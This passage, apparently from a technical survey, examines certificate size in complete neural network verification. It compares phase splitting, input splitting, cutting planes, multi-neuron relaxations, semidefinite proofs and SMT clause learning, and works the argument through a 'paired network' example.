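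Even with a minimum distance, a proof can need far more input boxes than phase cases. Let z = x_1 − x_2 with both inputs between −1 and 1, let the output be z − ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), which is always 0, and let a violation be an output of at least t. Splitting on the phase of ReLU(−z) gives a proof with two leaves. Suppose instead that we split the inputs, and a box contains the part of the diagonal from (c, c) to (c + s, c + s). The box also contains (c, c + s) and (c + s, c), where z is −s and s respectively. Halfway between these two points z is 0, but the triangle relaxation allows ReLU(−z) to be s/2 while ReLU(z) is 0. This makes the relaxed output s/2, so the box can close only if s is below 2t. The diagonal runs over a length of 2 in each coordinate, so the tree needs more than 1/t boxes. For t = 2^−20 that is over a million, although writing down this threshold takes only about 20 bits.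 Trees of input boxes therefore do not simulate trees of phase splits when the relaxation treats each neuron alone.

Input splitting can still work well on trained networks with few inputs. On 188 properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, Bunel and colleagues settled 98.40% within an hour by choosing the most useful input to split, while Reluplex settled 79.26% in two hours. Little of this gap comes from the type of split, since their phase-splitting version came close to their simplest input-splitting version. The gains came from tighter bounds and a better choice of splits. On networks that take 784-pixel images, input splitting solved only some of the easy properties, and a phase-splitting method did best. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) uses only phase splits because input splitting is inefficient in high dimensions.

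### The paired network needs 2^n leaves

The paired network shows how large these trees can become. Suppose a collection of convex cells covers its input cube, and a relaxation that treats each neuron separately closes every cell. The cells can be the leaves of a phase tree, boxes, or cells produced by any mixture of the two kinds of split.

The cube has 2^n corners, the points whose coordinates are all −1 or 1. Suppose that one cell contains two different corners, and let i be a coordinate in which they differ. Because the cell is convex, it also contains their midpoint, where x_i = 0. The neuron b_i = ReLU(−x_i) has the value 1 at one of the corners and 0 at the other. A convex relaxation that allows both of these values must also allow b_i = 1/2 at the midpoint. It must allow a_i = 0 there too, since that is the true value of ReLU(x_i). Because the relaxation treats the two neurons separately,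 it allows both values at once, which gives

d_i = x_i − a_i + b_i = 0 − 0 + 1/2 = 1/2

Every other unstable neuron can take its true value or, where the corners differ, its true value at the midpoint, so every other term is 0. The relaxed output is then 1/2, which counts as a violation, so the cell cannot close. Each cell in a valid certificate therefore contains at most one corner, and the certificate needs at least 2^n cells.

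No splitting order can avoid this, and neither can tighter bounds l and u, because x_i ranges from −1 to 1 in a cell with two such corners. Splitting on every b_i, and on none of the a_i, is enough and gives a tree with 2^n leaves. If b_i is active, then b_i = −x_i and the term d_i reduces to −a_i, which is at most 0. If b_i is inactive, the term is x_i − a_i, which is also at most 0 because a_i ≥ x_i.

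For n = 30, the tree has more than a billion leaves, while the proof by hand has 60 short cases. Each leaf has to rule out a violation of the whole output, so it must settle all n pairs together, and the numbers of cases for the individual pairs multiply.

The lower bound assumes that the relaxation treats each neuron separately. Adding the constraint a_i − b_i = x_i for every pair closes the query at the root, without any splitting. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) describes a verifier that adds constraints across neurons during the search. Plain trees also cannot reuse a fact from one branch in another, whereas solvers with clause learning can. Similar bounds exist in integer programming, where the trees branch on 0/1 variables instead of neuron phases.

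### Few inputs, few linear regions

The paired network has an exponential number of corners because its number of inputs grows with n. With a fixed number of inputs, a network with one hidden layer always has a tree of polynomial size. Each of its neurons changes phase on a hyperplane, which is a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, use the classical fact that N hyperplanes divide m-dimensional space into at most

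C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, m)

regions, where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the N hyperplanes. The network is linear on each region, so one linear program per region settles the query. A phase tree that splits only on neurons which are still unstable in the current case has at most this many leaves.

With two inputs and 100 neurons, the formula gives 5,051 regions, compared with 2^100 combinations of phases. For fixed m, the count grows like N^m, so it is polynomial in the number of neurons but exponential in the number of inputs. Even with only five inputs, a hidden layer of 300 neurons can have about 20 billion regions. In the paired network, a_i and b_i change phase on the same hyperplane, x_i = 0. These n hyperplanes divide the n-dimensional input space into exactly 2^n regions, which matches the lower bound.

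The guarantee weakens as networks get deeper. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, count on the order of w^(hm) regions for a network with m inputs and h hidden layers of at most w neurons each. They also prove that algorithms that simply go through all the regions have essentially the best possible running time, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that deciding the satisfiability of Boolean formulas with three literals per clause takes exponential time. This result limits running time but does not rule out much shorter certificates.

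### Which neuron to split first

The 2^n tree for the paired network splits only on the neurons b_i. A verifier that splits on the a_i first can end up with far more leaves if it computes the bounds l and u once, at the root, and keeps them for every case. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) report in *Clip-and-Verify* that existing verifiers do this for hidden neurons when they split on phases, because updating the bounds takes a lot of computation.

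In a single pair, if a_i is active, then a_i = x_i and the term d_i equals b_i. The triangle for b_i with the old bounds l = −1 and u = 1 still allows b_i = 1/2 at x_i = 0, so the case stays open. If a_i is inactive, the term is x_i + b_i, which the same triangle also allows to reach 1/2 at x_i = 0. Both cases still need a split on b_i, so the pair takes four leaves instead of two. For n pairs, a tree that splits every a_i first has 4^n leaves. With ten pairs, this is 1,048,576 leaves instead of 1,024. If the verifier updates the bounds after each split, the order of the splits makes no difference here, because an active a_i means x_i ≥ 0, which makes b_i inactive.

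The split on a_i is useless because a_i has a negative weight in the output. Only its lower lines matter for an upper bound, and together they already describe the ReLU exactly. The error comes from the upper line of b_i. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) bases a splitting rule called DRG on this asymmetry. DRG takes an input where the linear bound predicts a violation, measures how far each neuron's upper line lies above the true ReLU there, and multiplies this gap by the neuron's influence on the bound. A neuron scores zero if the verifier uses a lower line for it, because the verifier can improve that line by optimising its slope.

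Ignoring the lower lines greatly reduced the number of branches on networks trained on CIFAR-10. On queries that both versions of the rule solved, the average fell from 43,855 to 578 for one network, from 1,334 to 227 for a second and from 976 to 9 for a third.

Li and colleagues also compared DRG with two established rules inside α,β-CROWN. BaBSR, which Bunel and colleagues introduced, estimates the benefit of every possible split in one backward pass. FSB tries out candidate splits before choosing one. The table gives the mean number of branches, with the median in brackets.

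| CIFAR-10 network | BaBSR | DRG | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 1,699 (1) | 8 (0) | 6 (0) |
| Wide | 33,533 (5) | 52,884 (4) | 19,768 (3) |
| Base | 63,474 (52) | 48,757 (50) | 34,936 (32) |

The medians are far below the means, so a few difficult queries account for nearly all the branches. On the wide network, DRG has a lower median than BaBSR but a higher mean. Between 2% and 5% of queries on the wide and base networks timed out, and their trees would have grown further. When Li and colleagues replaced the influence measure in DRG with the gradient of the real network, the mean number of branches on the deep network rose from 8 to 310,939 for the same queries, so almost all of those branches came from poor choices of splits.

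A good splitting order also depends on the property. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) uses a small network with output −ReLU(2x_1) + ReLU(x_1 − x_2), where x_1 lies between −1 and 1 and x_2 between 0 and 1. The violation is an output of at most −0.5, which does occur. Splitting on the first neuron helps, because its inactive case has x_1 ≤ 0, which makes both neurons inactive and closes the case at once. Splitting on the second neuron closes neither case. But if the violation is an output of at least 0.5, which never occurs, the second neuron is the better choice, because splitting on it gives two leaves and the output is at most 0 in both. Starting with the first neuron gives three leaves, even with updated bounds, because the relaxation of its active case still allows an output of exactly 0.5.

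Swisa and Katz trained a program to choose splits by reinforcement learning, with a penalty that grows with the size of the subtree below each split. It timed out on 23 of 170 ACAS Xu safety queries, compared with 25 for BaBSR and 27 for the Polarity rule, and was about 10% faster on average than either. But it used more iterations of the solver's main loop, averaging about 839,000, compared with 779,000 for BaBSR and 795,000 for Polarity. These figures don't suggest that the learned rule finds shorter proofs, though they are an imperfect measure of proof size because iterations are not leaves and the averages include runs that timed out.

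### Which case to examine first

Choosing which case to examine next is different from choosing which neuron to split. If the query is safe and the splitting rule looks only at the current case, the order of cases doesn't affect the certificate, because the verifier has to close every leaf anyway. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) presents Oliva, a tool that first examines the cases most likely to contain a violation. Oliva was up to 25 times faster than earlier verifiers on MNIST and up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10, but it is particularly effective when a violation exists and the search can stop early.

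A verifier can also save time at the inner nodes. Along each path from the root, the bound usually improves until it is good enough to close a case. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the set of points where this happens the verdict boundary. Their tool, BMiner, makes several splits at once, then searches back for the first node on the path where the case closes. Its better version predicts where that node is from how quickly the bound has improved so far. Compared with α,β-CROWN, this version reduced average verification time by 17.0% to 29.2%, depending on the network, and by 44.7% in the best case. Since inner nodes make up about half of a binary tree, skipping all of them would save at most about half the bounding work if the tree stayed the same.

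The search works because bounds rarely get worse after a split. Ren and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN on five networks. For four of them, the bound never fell along 97.4% to 98.8% of the paths in the search tree, and for the fifth the share was 72.3%. When a bound does fall, it is because the optimiser has found worse slopes. The stored proof can keep the earlier bound, because a linear bound that holds for a case also holds for every part of it.

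### Clipping the cases

Keeping old bounds can increase the number of leaves by much more than the step from 2^n to 4^n. Take n copies of the pair x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) that all read the same input x, and again let a violation be a total of at least 1/2. With updated bounds, a single split fixes the phases of all the neurons and gives two leaves. With the root bounds, every phase tree needs at least 2^n leaves, because each leaf must fix the phases of all n copies of ReLU(−x). The point x = 0 satisfies the inequalities of every case, and any unsplit copy of ReLU(−x) can still take the value 1/2 there.

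*Clip-and-Verify* updates the bounds with less computation. Each split yields a linear inequality on the inputs, and complete clipping uses these inequalities to tighten the ranges of selected hidden neurons. For a single inequality, the best bound requires finding only one multiplier, however many inputs there are. In the example, x ≥ 0 implies that the input of every ReLU(−x) is at most 0. Adding complete clipping to a phase-splitting verifier raised the number of proved properties from 119 to 126 on a CIFAR-100 benchmark and from 135 to 140 on a Tiny ImageNet benchmark.

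With input splitting, clipping can also discard parts of a box. Suppose the verifier has shown that the safety margin is at least w · x + c, and the property holds wherever the margin is not negative. Even if this bound is negative somewhere in the box, it proves the property wherever w · x + c ≥ 0. The verifier then only has to check the rest of the box, which it can often enclose in a smaller box. This step is called relaxed clipping. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of complete clipping on the benchmarks lsnc (neural network controllers), ACAS Xu, and nn4sys (networks for computer systems).

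| Benchmark | Subproblems, α,β-CROWN | Subproblems, complete clipping | Time in seconds, before and after | Properties proved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142,293,985 | 5,334,421 | 115.27 → 84.30 | 40 → 40 |
| ACAS Xu | 7,154,387 | 1,533,068 | 280.51 → 168.57 | 138 → 139 |
| nn4sys | 4,440,252 | 2,141,288 | 1,580.66 → 2,846.06 | 194 → 194 |

For the same 40 lsnc properties, complete clipping needed about 27 times fewer subproblems but saved only about a quarter of the time, since each subproblem took longer. On nn4sys, the extra work took more time than it saved.

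Clipping probably also reduces the certificate's size by a smaller factor than the number of subproblems. A clipped case relies on linear bounds from the nodes above it, so the certificate must keep some of the inner-node bounds that an ordinary tree can discard, or the checker must recompute them. The certificate may also need multipliers for each neuron whose range has become smaller. For the original paired network, clipping cannot prevent exponential growth, because each linear bound proves safety on a convex piece of the input region, which contains at most one corner of the cube by the argument above.

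The largest trees are impractical to store in full. On a stability property of a quadrotor controller, α,β-CROWN timed out after three days without clipping, but finished in about 22 hours with complete clipping, generating 1,112,917,436 subproblems. At one kilobyte per subproblem, a full record would take more than a terabyte.

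## Constraints that relate several neurons

A splitting tree for the paired network must settle each pair again in every case that the other pairs create. A cut avoids this repetition. It is an extra linear constraint that holds for the true network but not for the current relaxation, so a certificate can prove it once and use it in every case. A wrong cut could exclude a real violation, so the checker needs a proof of each cut.

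### A linear-size certificate for the paired network

As before, let a_i = ReLU(x_i) and b_i = ReLU(−x_i). The relation that the triangles miss is a_i − b_i = x_i. To bound the output from above, only one half of this equation is needed:

x_i − a_i + b_i ≤ 0

The proof splits on the phase of b_i, as the tree with 2^n leaves does, but only once per pair. The left side becomes x_i − a_i if b_i is inactive and −a_i if b_i is active, and neither can be positive.

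Each case adds two constraints with multiplier 1. The other half of the equation has a similar proof that splits on a_i. Adding the n cuts shows that the output is at most 0, but a violation requires it to be at least 1/2. The certificate has 2n small leaves and a final list of n multipliers, all equal to 1, so the number of entries is linear in n. This takes about n log n bits if we count the names of the neurons. The format must let a leaf list only its nonzero multipliers, because the certificate would take space proportional to n² if each of the 2n leaves had an entry for every constraint in the network.

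Together with the lower bound of 2^n cells from the previous section, this gives an exponential separation between two proof systems:

- **Covers without cuts.** A certificate divides the input region into convex cells, by phase splits, input splits or both, and closes each cell with the triangle relaxation. The paired network needs at least 2^n cells.
- **Lists of cuts.** A certificate is a list of linear inequalities ending in a contradiction. Each inequality has a tree of at most two leaves, and each leaf has a Farkas vector that may use the triangles, the phase fixed in that leaf and earlier inequalities on the list. The paired network needs n cuts.

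Lists of cuts simulate covers without cuts if they may also contain larger trees with both kinds of split, because an ordinary tree is then a list with one entry. The separation does not extend to trees whose leaves use relaxations of several neurons at once.

### Joint relaxations of small groups

One source of cuts is a joint relaxation of several neurons. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues introduced k-ReLU, which approximates k neurons of the same layer together, in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*. In each of the 2^k combinations of phases, the neurons' outputs are linear functions of their inputs, so the possible values form a polytope. The relaxation is the convex hull of these polytopes, the smallest convex region that contains them, and the inequalities that describe it are the new constraints.

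The inputs to a_i and b_i are x_i and −x_i. Every possible point satisfies a_i − b_i = x_i, so every point of the convex hull does too. A group of two neurons is therefore enough to produce the cut.

The method works here because the verifier uses the fact that one input is the negative of the other. If it used only the bounds of −1 and 1 on each input, the region of inputs would be a square, and the joint convex hull would add no constraints to those of the two separate triangles. Grouping a_1 with a_2 doesn't help either, because x_1 and x_2 are independent. A verifier that lists the neurons as a_1, …, a_n, b_1, …, b_n and pairs neighbours therefore finds no useful constraint for any n above 1.

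Larger groups would make the choice less critical, but the computation they require grows quickly. A referee's report published by NeurIPS (2019) explains that describing a whole layer would take exponentially many inequalities, which is why k-ReLU divides the layer into small sets. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) replaced the exact convex hull with a faster approximation that also handles other activation functions. Compared with earlier work, it verified up to 14% more images on ReLU networks, up to 30% more on sigmoid networks and up to 34% more on tanh networks.

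A checker can confirm an inequality for a ReLU group without repeating any of this geometry, using one Farkas vector for each combination of phases. A group of k neurons therefore needs at most 2^k small proofs per inequality, regardless of the size of the network. The certificate must also prove the method's assumptions about the group's inputs, such as their bounds.

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, construct their constraints in almost this form. They add joint constraints for only a few neurons, which they choose with a rule adapted from the heuristics for choosing splits. For neurons with inputs z_1, …, z_d and outputs y_1, …, y_d, their inequalities look like

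ε_1(y_1 − s_1 z_1) + … + ε_d(y_d − s_d z_d) ≤ c

where every ε is −1, 0 or 1 and at least two are nonzero. The slopes s come from the upper lines of the single-neuron relaxations in one family of constraints, and from the lower lines in another. To find c, the method bounds the left side for each combination of phases and keeps the weakest bound.

In the paired network, the upper lines have slope 1/2. With ε = −1 for a_i and ε = 1 for b_i, the left side is

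−(a_i − x_i/2) + (b_i + x_i/2) = x_i − a_i + b_i

which is exactly the expression in the cut. All four combinations of phases allow c = 0. If both neurons are active, for example, the expression equals −x_i, and x_i ≥ 0 because a_i is active.

A group of d neurons has 3^d − 2d − 1 choices of ε. With both families of slopes and a proof for each combination of phases, a group of two neurons needs up to 32 small proofs, a group of three up to 320, and a group of four up to 2,304. Shmuel and Katz use groups of two or three. A certificate can be much smaller than a full record of the verifier's work because it can omit every inequality that the final proof does not use.

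### How a cut enters the bound

A verifier does not need a linear programming solver to use a cut. Suppose it wants an upper bound on an expression e, and a cut has the form g ≤ 0. For any multiplier β ≥ 0, the term −βg is never negative, so

e ≤ e − βg

and an upper bound on the right side is also an upper bound on e. The verifier can continue its usual backward pass with the new expression and adjust β by gradient descent. In the paired network, e is the sum of the expressions x_i − a_i + b_i, and each of them is also a g. Setting every β to 1 cancels the whole expression and leaves the bound 0.

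The certificate stores the multipliers. As with optimised slopes, a poor choice only loosens the bound. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* applies PRIMA's constraints this way inside a splitting tree, in its verifier MN-BaB. Each leaf needs its own multipliers, but all leaves can share one proof of each constraint.

### Cuts from integer programming

Joint relaxations such as k-ReLU relate neurons within one layer. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended the backward pass to handle any linear constraint on the network, whichever layers its variables come from. In its method, GCP-CROWN, these constraints, called cuts, can also include indicators, which are variables equal to 1 if a neuron is active and 0 if inactive. The relaxation lets an indicator take any value between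 0 and 1.

The cuts come from CPLEX, a general solver for mixed integer programs, which are linear programs with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Zhang and colleagues turn off the solver's branching so that it only searches for cuts. The solver runs on ordinary processors while the verifier splits cases on a graphics processor and picks up new cuts as they arrive. Because the solver works on the original query, its cuts hold in every case of the tree.

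The paired network shows what such a cut can look like and how to justify it. Let q_i be the indicator of b_i. The standard integer encoding of this neuron includes b_i ≤ q_i and b_i ≤ −x_i + 1 − q_i. Combining the first with a_i ≥ x_i, and the second with a_i ≥ 0, gives

x_i − a_i + b_i ≤ q_i and x_i − a_i + b_i ≤ 1 − q_i

At q_i = 1/2 these inequalities allow the familiar false value of 1/2. But q_i must be 0 or 1, and in both cases one of the two right sides is 0, which proves the cut. Mixed integer rounding, a classical technique that integer programming solvers use to generate cuts, uses the same kind of two-case argument. A certificate must include this derivation for each cut, because the inequality that a solver exports is not evidence of its own truth.

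### Cuts from closed cases

General solvers become too slow on large networks. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* therefore obtains its cuts from the splitting tree itself, in a method called BICCOS. Suppose the verifier closes the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Then no violation has both neurons inactive, so the indicators of any violation satisfy z_1 + z_3 ≥ 1. In general, if a closed case makes the neurons in a set P active and those in a set M inactive, the cut is

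(sum of z_i over P) − (sum of z_i over M) ≤ |P| − 1

where |P| is the number of neurons in P. The proof of this cut is the certificate of the closed leaf, which a tree contains anyway.

Used unchanged, the cut would help little, because after a first split on neuron 1, every case on the other side of the tree has z_1 = 1 and already satisfies z_1 + z_3 ≥ 1. BICCOS therefore tries to drop some of the splits and close the larger case that remains. If it succeeds, the new cut involves fewer neurons and excludes more. BICCOS also grows several shallow trees with different splits before the main search, since a cut from one tree can help in another. A shortened cut needs a new leaf certificate, which may rely on earlier cuts, so the full certificate must list each cut after those it depends on.

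These cuts constrain only the phases, which is not enough for the paired network. Suppose that two corners of the input cube satisfy all the splits of a case and all the cuts found so far. Their midpoint also satisfies them if each indicator is set halfway between its values at the two corners. As in the proof of the 2^n bound, the relaxation allows a violation at this midpoint. The cuts involve only indicators, so they do not rule out the violation, and the case stays open. Each closed case can therefore exclude at most one corner that earlier cuts had not excluded, so the verifier must close at least 2^n cases. The cut that solves the paired network in one step relates the neurons' values.

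### Measured gains

Zhang and colleagues tested GCP-CROWN on the oval20 benchmark, which has 100 properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks. They compared it with β-CROWN, the same verifier without cuts, and set a time limit of one hour per property.

| Network | Mean branches, without → with cuts | Mean time in seconds | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 208,018 → 2,581 | 118.23 → 4.07 | 3% → 0% |
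| Wide | 116,913 → 2,095 | 78.32 → 3.02 | 2% → 0% |
| Deep | 41 → 111 | 5.69 → 3.87 | 0% → 0% |

Cuts reduced the number of branches by a factor of about 80 on the base network and 56 on the wide one. On the deep network, cuts increased the number, but it was small without them. Queries that timed out account for part of the difference on the first two networks, since a run without cuts keeps adding branches for the full hour. The table leaves out the proofs of the cuts, so the certificates would shrink by less than the trees.

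On the harder oval21 benchmark, GCP-CROWN verified 23 of 30 properties, compared with 11 for the best tools in the 2021 verification competition. An attack found violations of three properties, so at most 27 were provable. An integer programming solver alone, given good starting bounds from α-CROWN, verified 15. It explored far fewer branches than the specialised verifiers, and Zhang and colleagues attribute its success to the cuts it finds before branching.

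Joint relaxations show a similar effect. For the residual network ResNet6-A, MN-BaB's constraints reduced the number of subproblems needed to prove the same bound by two to three orders of magnitude. With the same splitting rule, the share of the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images that were verified rose much less, from 42% to 47%. A new rule raised it to 55% by splitting the neurons on which the joint constraints depend most and accounting for the computation each split requires.

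BICCOS is most useful on networks that are too large for an integer programming solver. On a CIFAR-100 benchmark from 2024, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN each verified 119 properties, and BICCOS verified 125. On a Tiny ImageNet benchmark, β-CROWN verified 135, GCP-CROWN 134 and BICCOS 140. The networks in these benchmarks have between 14.4 and 31.6 million parameters. The gain was larger on a smaller CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, where the share of verified images rose from 47.5% with β-CROWN to 49.0% with GCP-CROWN and 54.5% with BICCOS. Attacks succeed on 35% of the images, so no method could verify more than 65%.

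Adding too many joint constraints can reduce the number of queries a verifier solves. Shmuel and Katz compared three versions of the verifier Marabou on 344 robustness queries, with a limit of 235 minutes each. The version with single-neuron bounds solved 202. Adding joint constraints for a few chosen neurons raised this to 301, but adding them for nearly all neurons lowered it to 94, because computing the constraints took too long. The exception was a network that combines ReLU with multiplication and softmax, on which the version with constraints for nearly all neurons solved all 36 queries, while the selective version solved 29 and the single-neuron version 10.

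### Semidefinite and sum-of-squares certificates

Quadratic constraints can also relate neurons to each other. A number y equals ReLU(x) exactly when

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(y − x) = 0

The last equation forces y to be either 0 or x. Let z = ReLU(−x), which likewise satisfies z ≥ 0, z ≥ −x and z(z + x) = 0. The two equations say that xy = y² and xz = −z². With these substitutions,

(y − z − x)² = x² + y² + z² − 2yz − 2xy + 2xz = x² − y² − z² − 2yz

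This does not yet settle anything, because x² could be large. But y − x and z + x are both nonnegative, so their product is too, and the same substitutions give

(y − x)(z + x) = −x² + y² + z² + yz

Adding the two lines leaves −yz, which is at most 0. The left sides are both at least 0, so both equal 0 and y − z = x. This proves the cut for the paired network without splitting into cases.

A sum-of-squares certificate writes such an argument as a single identity between polynomials, which the checker confirms by multiplying everything out:

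(y − z − x)² + (y − x)(z + x) + yz = y(y − x) + z(z + x)

The right side is 0 for the true network, and each term on the left is nonnegative. The sum-of-squares certificate for the paired network needs one copy of this identity for each pair, so its size also grows linearly with n.

Verifiers search for these proofs with semidefinite programming. A semidefinite relaxation introduces a new variable for each product of two quantities and requires the matrix of these variables to be positive semidefinite. In effect, it allows the variables to take any values that could be averages of the products over some random choice of x, y and z. The choice of which products to constrain therefore matters. Suppose x is 1 or −1 with equal probability, y is always 0 and z = (1 − x)/2. On average, these values satisfy both equations and all the linear inequalities above, yet the average of x − y + z is 1/2,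 no better than the triangle bound. The product (y − x)(z + x) averages −1/2, so requiring that average to be nonnegative excludes this false solution.

In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) introduced a semidefinite relaxation for arbitrary ReLU networks. It was tighter than earlier relaxations and gave useful guarantees for three networks that were trained without taking it into account. In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (2020) studied a least-squares version of the problem, for which the semidefinite certificate is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions but usually too conservative for several hidden layers.

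The certificate can be fairly short. It consists of multipliers for the constraints, from which the checker computes the matrix that has to be positive semidefinite. With a fixed number of constraints per neuron, the number of multipliers is proportional to the number of neurons, N, but including the products of all pairs of inequalities would raise it to the order of N². The matrix has about N²/2 distinct entries, and standard methods take on the order of N³ steps to test whether it is positive semidefinite. For the convolutional network with 34,688 hidden neurons on which Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ, a full matrix would have about 600 million distinct entries.

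Finding the multipliers is also slow. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) introduced SDP-FO, a method designed to use less memory. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, SDP-FO took more than 20 hours per image on an MNIST network trained against attacks and verified 43.4% of the images. GCP-CROWN, which combines linear constraints with splitting, verified 72.0% in an average of 19.9 seconds. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, SDP-FO verified 32.8% in more than 25 hours per image, and GCP-CROWN verified 48.5% in 57.8 seconds.

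### The universal convex barrier

Joint relaxations get past the single-neuron barrier, but Mao and colleagues prove that those working layer by layer have a limit too. They consider the strongest such relaxation, which takes the convex region computed for one layer, finds the exact convex hull of the next layer's possible outputs on that region, and passes the result on. It may relate all the neurons of a layer at once, with no limit on computation. Even so, for every input polytope and every number T, there is a ReLU network whose true minimum exceeds the relaxation's lower bound by at least T.

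Their proof needs only one input. Let x lie between −1 and 1, let u_1 = ReLU(x + 1) and u_2 = ReLU(x), and let the output be

2|u_1 − 1| + 2|u_2 − 1/2|

The next layer can compute each absolute value as ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v). As x increases, the point (u_1, u_2) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1), and the output never falls below 1. But the convex hull of this path contains (1, 1/2), the midpoint of the path's endpoints, where the output would be 0. Later layers cannot exclude this unreachable point, because their constraints no longer involve x. Multiplying the output by T changes the error from 1 to T.

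The result also covers constraints that span several consecutive layers, as long as they span at most a fixed fraction (below 1) of the layers. One can insert layers that pass their inputs on unchanged until the two halves of the network are too far apart for any single constraint to connect them. Mao and colleagues extend the result to all non-polynomial activation functions and call it the universal convex barrier. A relaxation that spans all the layers is exact, but computing it amounts to solving the original query.

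The barrier does not apply to the paired network because that network has only one hidden layer. Its output is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons, and a weighted sum over a convex hull always reaches its maximum at a true point. Mao and colleagues credit *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) with the result that joint relaxations with a sufficient budget can bound every network with one hidden layer exactly. That budget can be enormous, since short certificates for all queries with one hidden layer would imply NP = coNP. In the paired network, however, the convex hull of the whole layer splits into n small, independent parts, one for each pair.

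The barrier also does not apply to lists of cuts, since a cut may relate any layers and its proof may split into cases. In the one-input example, a single split on u_2 proves that the output is at least 1. If x ≤ 0, then u_2 = 0 and the second term alone equals 1. If x ≥ 0, the two terms are at least 2x and 1 − 2x. So this query has a two-leaf tree even with single-neuron bounds, but a layer-by-layer relaxation without splits cannot certify it. The paired network is the reverse case, so neither system simulates the other.

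One of the two remedies Mao and colleagues propose is to rewrite the network. They prove that every ReLU network can be replaced by one that computes the same function on the input region and that the layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. Their construction copies all the inputs into every hidden layer. This adds only polynomially many neurons, though they warn that computing the relaxation may still be intractable. In the one-input example, however, copying the input alone is not enough. With x as a third coordinate, the ends of the path are (0, 0, −1) and (2, 1, 1), and their midpoint (1, 1/2, 0) still gives an output of 0.

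An equivalent network of the required kind does exist, because one can clip the output to its true range. If f is the output, m its true minimum and M its true maximum, then

m + ReLU(f − m) − ReLU(f − M)

equals f on the whole input region, and a joint relaxation of the two new neurons gives exactly the bounds m and M. But building this network requires the answer in advance, and a checker would need a proof that it agrees with the original. The remedy therefore shows what ReLU networks can express under joint relaxations, without giving a shorter certificate for the network one started with.

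The other remedy is to partition the input region so that the image of each piece remains a convex polytope at every layer. The relaxation is then exact on each piece, and the number of pieces never has to exceed the number of phase combinations that occur. To show that it can be far smaller, Mao and colleagues use a network that computes the maximum of d inputs between 0 and 1 by comparing them one at a time:

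m_1 = x_1, m_j = x_j + ReLU(m_{j−1} − x_j) for j from 2 to d

The joint relaxation proves that the maximum is at most 1 without any partition, and its number of constraints grows linearly with d. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5 even for d = 2, and Mao and colleagues count 2^(d−1) branches for a verifier that relies on single-neuron bounds.

That count assumes the verifier starts with the first comparison. If it splits on the last neuron first, the inactive case has output x_d, which is at most 1, and closes immediately. The active case has output m_{d−1}, which is the same problem with one fewer input. Repeating this gives a tree with only d leaves. The example therefore shows only that a bad splitting order can make the tree much larger and, unlike the paired network, does not separate the two proof systems.

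## SMT certificates: learned clauses and new facts

A verifier proves a cut once and can then use it in every case. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) handle formulas that combine Boolean logic with a theory such as arithmetic, and they reuse clauses in the same way. Each time a combination of choices fails, the solver learns a clause that excludes it, and the record of these clauses can serve as a certificate. How much this shortens a proof depends on which facts the clauses can include. For the paired network, learning clauses about ReLU phases doesn't shorten the proof, but adding one new kind of fact reduces it from exponential to linear length.

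### How the solver divides the work

An SMT solver for ReLU networks has two parts. A SAT solver, a program for purely Boolean formulas, handles one variable per ReLU neuron, which is true if the neuron is active. An arithmetic solver handles the linear constraints: the network's equations, the input region, the violation, and whatever follows from the phases chosen so far. They work together in a loop:

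1. The SAT solver chooses a phase for an undecided neuron.
2. The arithmetic solver adds the linear constraints for this phase and tightens its bounds. If the new bounds fix other phases, it reports them to the SAT solver.
3. If the linear constraints contradict each other, the arithmetic solver returns a theory lemma, a clause saying that the phases involved cannot all hold.
4. The SAT solver adds the lemma to its clauses, undoes the choices that conflict with it and continues.

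The loop ends with a violation if the arithmetic solver finds an input that fits a complete choice of phases, or with a proof of safety if the clauses alone become contradictory. This design is called DPLL(T), where DPLL is the classical backtracking algorithm for SAT and T stands for the theory. The version with clause learning is often called CDCL(T), where CDCL stands for conflict-driven clause learning.

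Reluplex (Katz and colleagues, 2017) came out of this tradition. It extends the simplex algorithm to handle ReLU constraints directly, repairing violated constraints one at a time and splitting on a neuron only if the repairs keep failing. *Proof-Driven Clause Learning in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) counts Reluplex among the first attempts at a DPLL(T) verifier, but notes that most modern verifiers do not follow this design. They either mix Boolean and arithmetic reasoning completely or separate them so strictly that little information passes between the two.

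### Trees repeat work

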